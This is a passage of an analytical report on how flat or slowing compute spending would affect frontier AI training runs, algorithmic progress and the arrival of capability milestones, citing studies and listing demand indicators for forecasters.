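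Anthropic may not be typical. According to IT之家, it believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it doesn't have their data. Since June it has recommended that regulators cover large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it supported earlier, partly because the higher threshold misses some capable models.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is cheap by the standards of 2026. At 40% utilization it takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. A developer could still afford runs of this size in a severe slump, but it would have much more trouble paying for all its experiments or for a run a hundred times as large.

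To see how much demand matters for the largest runs, suppose that Nesov's new guess is right and the run receives a constant share of the compute stock:

| Path from early 2027 | Largest run four years later, constant share | With ten times the share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending is flat | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Spending rises 25% a year | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training compute grows 5× a year | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | |

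Both slower paths fall far below the trend but differ from each other by less than a factor of two. How a developer divides its chips could matter much more than whether its spending stays flat or grows modestly. Forecasters should therefore estimate spending and chip allocation separately, instead of just extrapolating the trend in training compute.

### Can better algorithms replace compute?

Researchers measure the combined effect of chips and algorithms as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained with the same number of operations as last year's has three times the effective compute.

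Estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI and MIT earlier estimated 2.8× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 6× a year by putting many benchmarks on one scale to compare models across time. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. These multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9× a year.

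Patel and Han used very small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and measured only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Their result may therefore understate progress at the leading companies. But it suggests that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data, which also costs money to collect and filter.

How much a slump slows growth in effective compute depends on whether algorithms keep improving when developers stop getting many more chips. Suppose training compute has been growing 5× a year and algorithms have been improving 3.5× a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 17.5×. If spending goes flat and algorithmic progress is unaffected, effective compute still grows 4.6× a year, which is slightly more than half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, effective compute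 grows about a sixth as fast on the same scale.

Evidence supports both possibilities. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the more compute-intensive ones, the compute needed for development had doubled every year. However, Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, because many useful ideas need few resources.

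Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers and chips both contribute:

*pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If research compute stays flat instead of quadrupling, progress is 46% slower. If AI quadruples research labor by doing the work of many more researchers, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast without any new chips. Quadrupling both would make it four times as fast. A company whose AI gets better at research therefore has a reason to buy more chips for it. Tadepalli argues that this extra compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli's adjustment reduces the share to less than half.

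OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss might seem to show algorithms taking over from compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. (Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast, is now at METR.)

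But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, explains the sudden improvement differently. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use chips it had already accumulated. If that is right, part of the improvement came from delayed growth in compute, and improvement won't continue at the same pace.

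Loss is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but the totals in the December statement include that compute and were still mostly below 10²⁶ FLOP.

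Better algorithms have clearly replaced a lot of training compute, as Anthropic's models show, but it is much less clear that they can replace research compute. Anthropic found its improvements while its total compute spending was growing fourfold a year, so its success doesn't show what a company with flat spending could achieve. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, but notes that experiments also need compute.

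### How much later would new capabilities arrive?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI capabilities. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

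In their model, a longer time horizon requires more effective compute. Algorithms improve as a company runs more experiments, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. After a while, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the whole model reduces to:

*growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute*

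Here *c* is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

The researchers checked part of the model with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that come in several sizes. Within a family, the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in ability come mostly from compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, though it leveled off somewhat among the largest language models. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not decisive evidence.

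OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3× a year. If time horizons keep pace with research compute, we can roughly estimate their growth under the spending paths above. With spending up 25% a year, research compute would eventually grow by 1.625× a year, and the time horizon would double every 17 months. With flat spending, research compute would eventually grow by 1.3× a year, and the time horizon would double every 32 months. The slowdown would be gradual because the compute stock grows faster at first. In the model, the doubling time is about 14 months in the first year of flat spending.

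Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that can succeed at one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can succeed at them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. These delays assume that OpenAI keeps increasing its spending, so a stall in demand would produce longer ones.

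METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), was less pessimistic. It estimates that if each doubling of the time horizon took twice as long, AI would become able to complete one-month tasks 4.8 years later. But METR expected compute limits to slow progress only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms.

The largest uncertainty is automated research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. Larsen and Dean (2026) take this possibility more seriously in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would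 delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year. The cap would be a very large cut for their example company, which starts with 64% of its compute in such research.

These estimates answer different questions, but together they show that the effect of weak demand depends heavily on whether compute limits research. If it does, several years of weak demand could delay major capabilities by even longer, but if AI can speed up research with existing chips, a slump might delay them by a year or less. The 2026 evidence doesn't settle which is right, and METR's original set of tasks has become too easy to measure the newest models well.

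### What a forecaster should watch

Training runs might not change until a year or two after the growth of installed chips had slowed, so a forecaster who waits for a smaller one would notice weak demand very late. These measures should change earlier:

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | A sign of weaker demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' revenue | Anthropic up 47% in a quarter | Several quarters of slow growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI |
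| Compute costs as a share of revenue | 58% at Anthropic, up from 48% | A further rise without new short-term rentals |
| Interest on chip loans without a supplier's guarantee | 8.5% on Anthropic's racks | Much higher rates, or no lenders |
| Rents for existing chips | Mixed, with some well below their peaks | Falls of much more than a third in a year |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans | Higher for 2027 | Cuts by companies that have cash, chips and power available |
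| Leading developers' share of world compute | 15–20% for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 | A falling share while total supply keeps growing |

None of these measures is reliable alone. The rise in Anthropic's compute costs relative to sales that Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* came from short-term rentals during a shortage, which suggests strong demand. The same ratio could also rise because sales had slowed, which would suggest weakening demand.

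Figures on how developers use their chips would help most with forecasts of training compute. Anthropic has begun to publish some, with a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify such disclosures. If several developers regularly published such figures, a forecaster could tell whether training runs were small because money was short or because researchers had found better uses for the chips.
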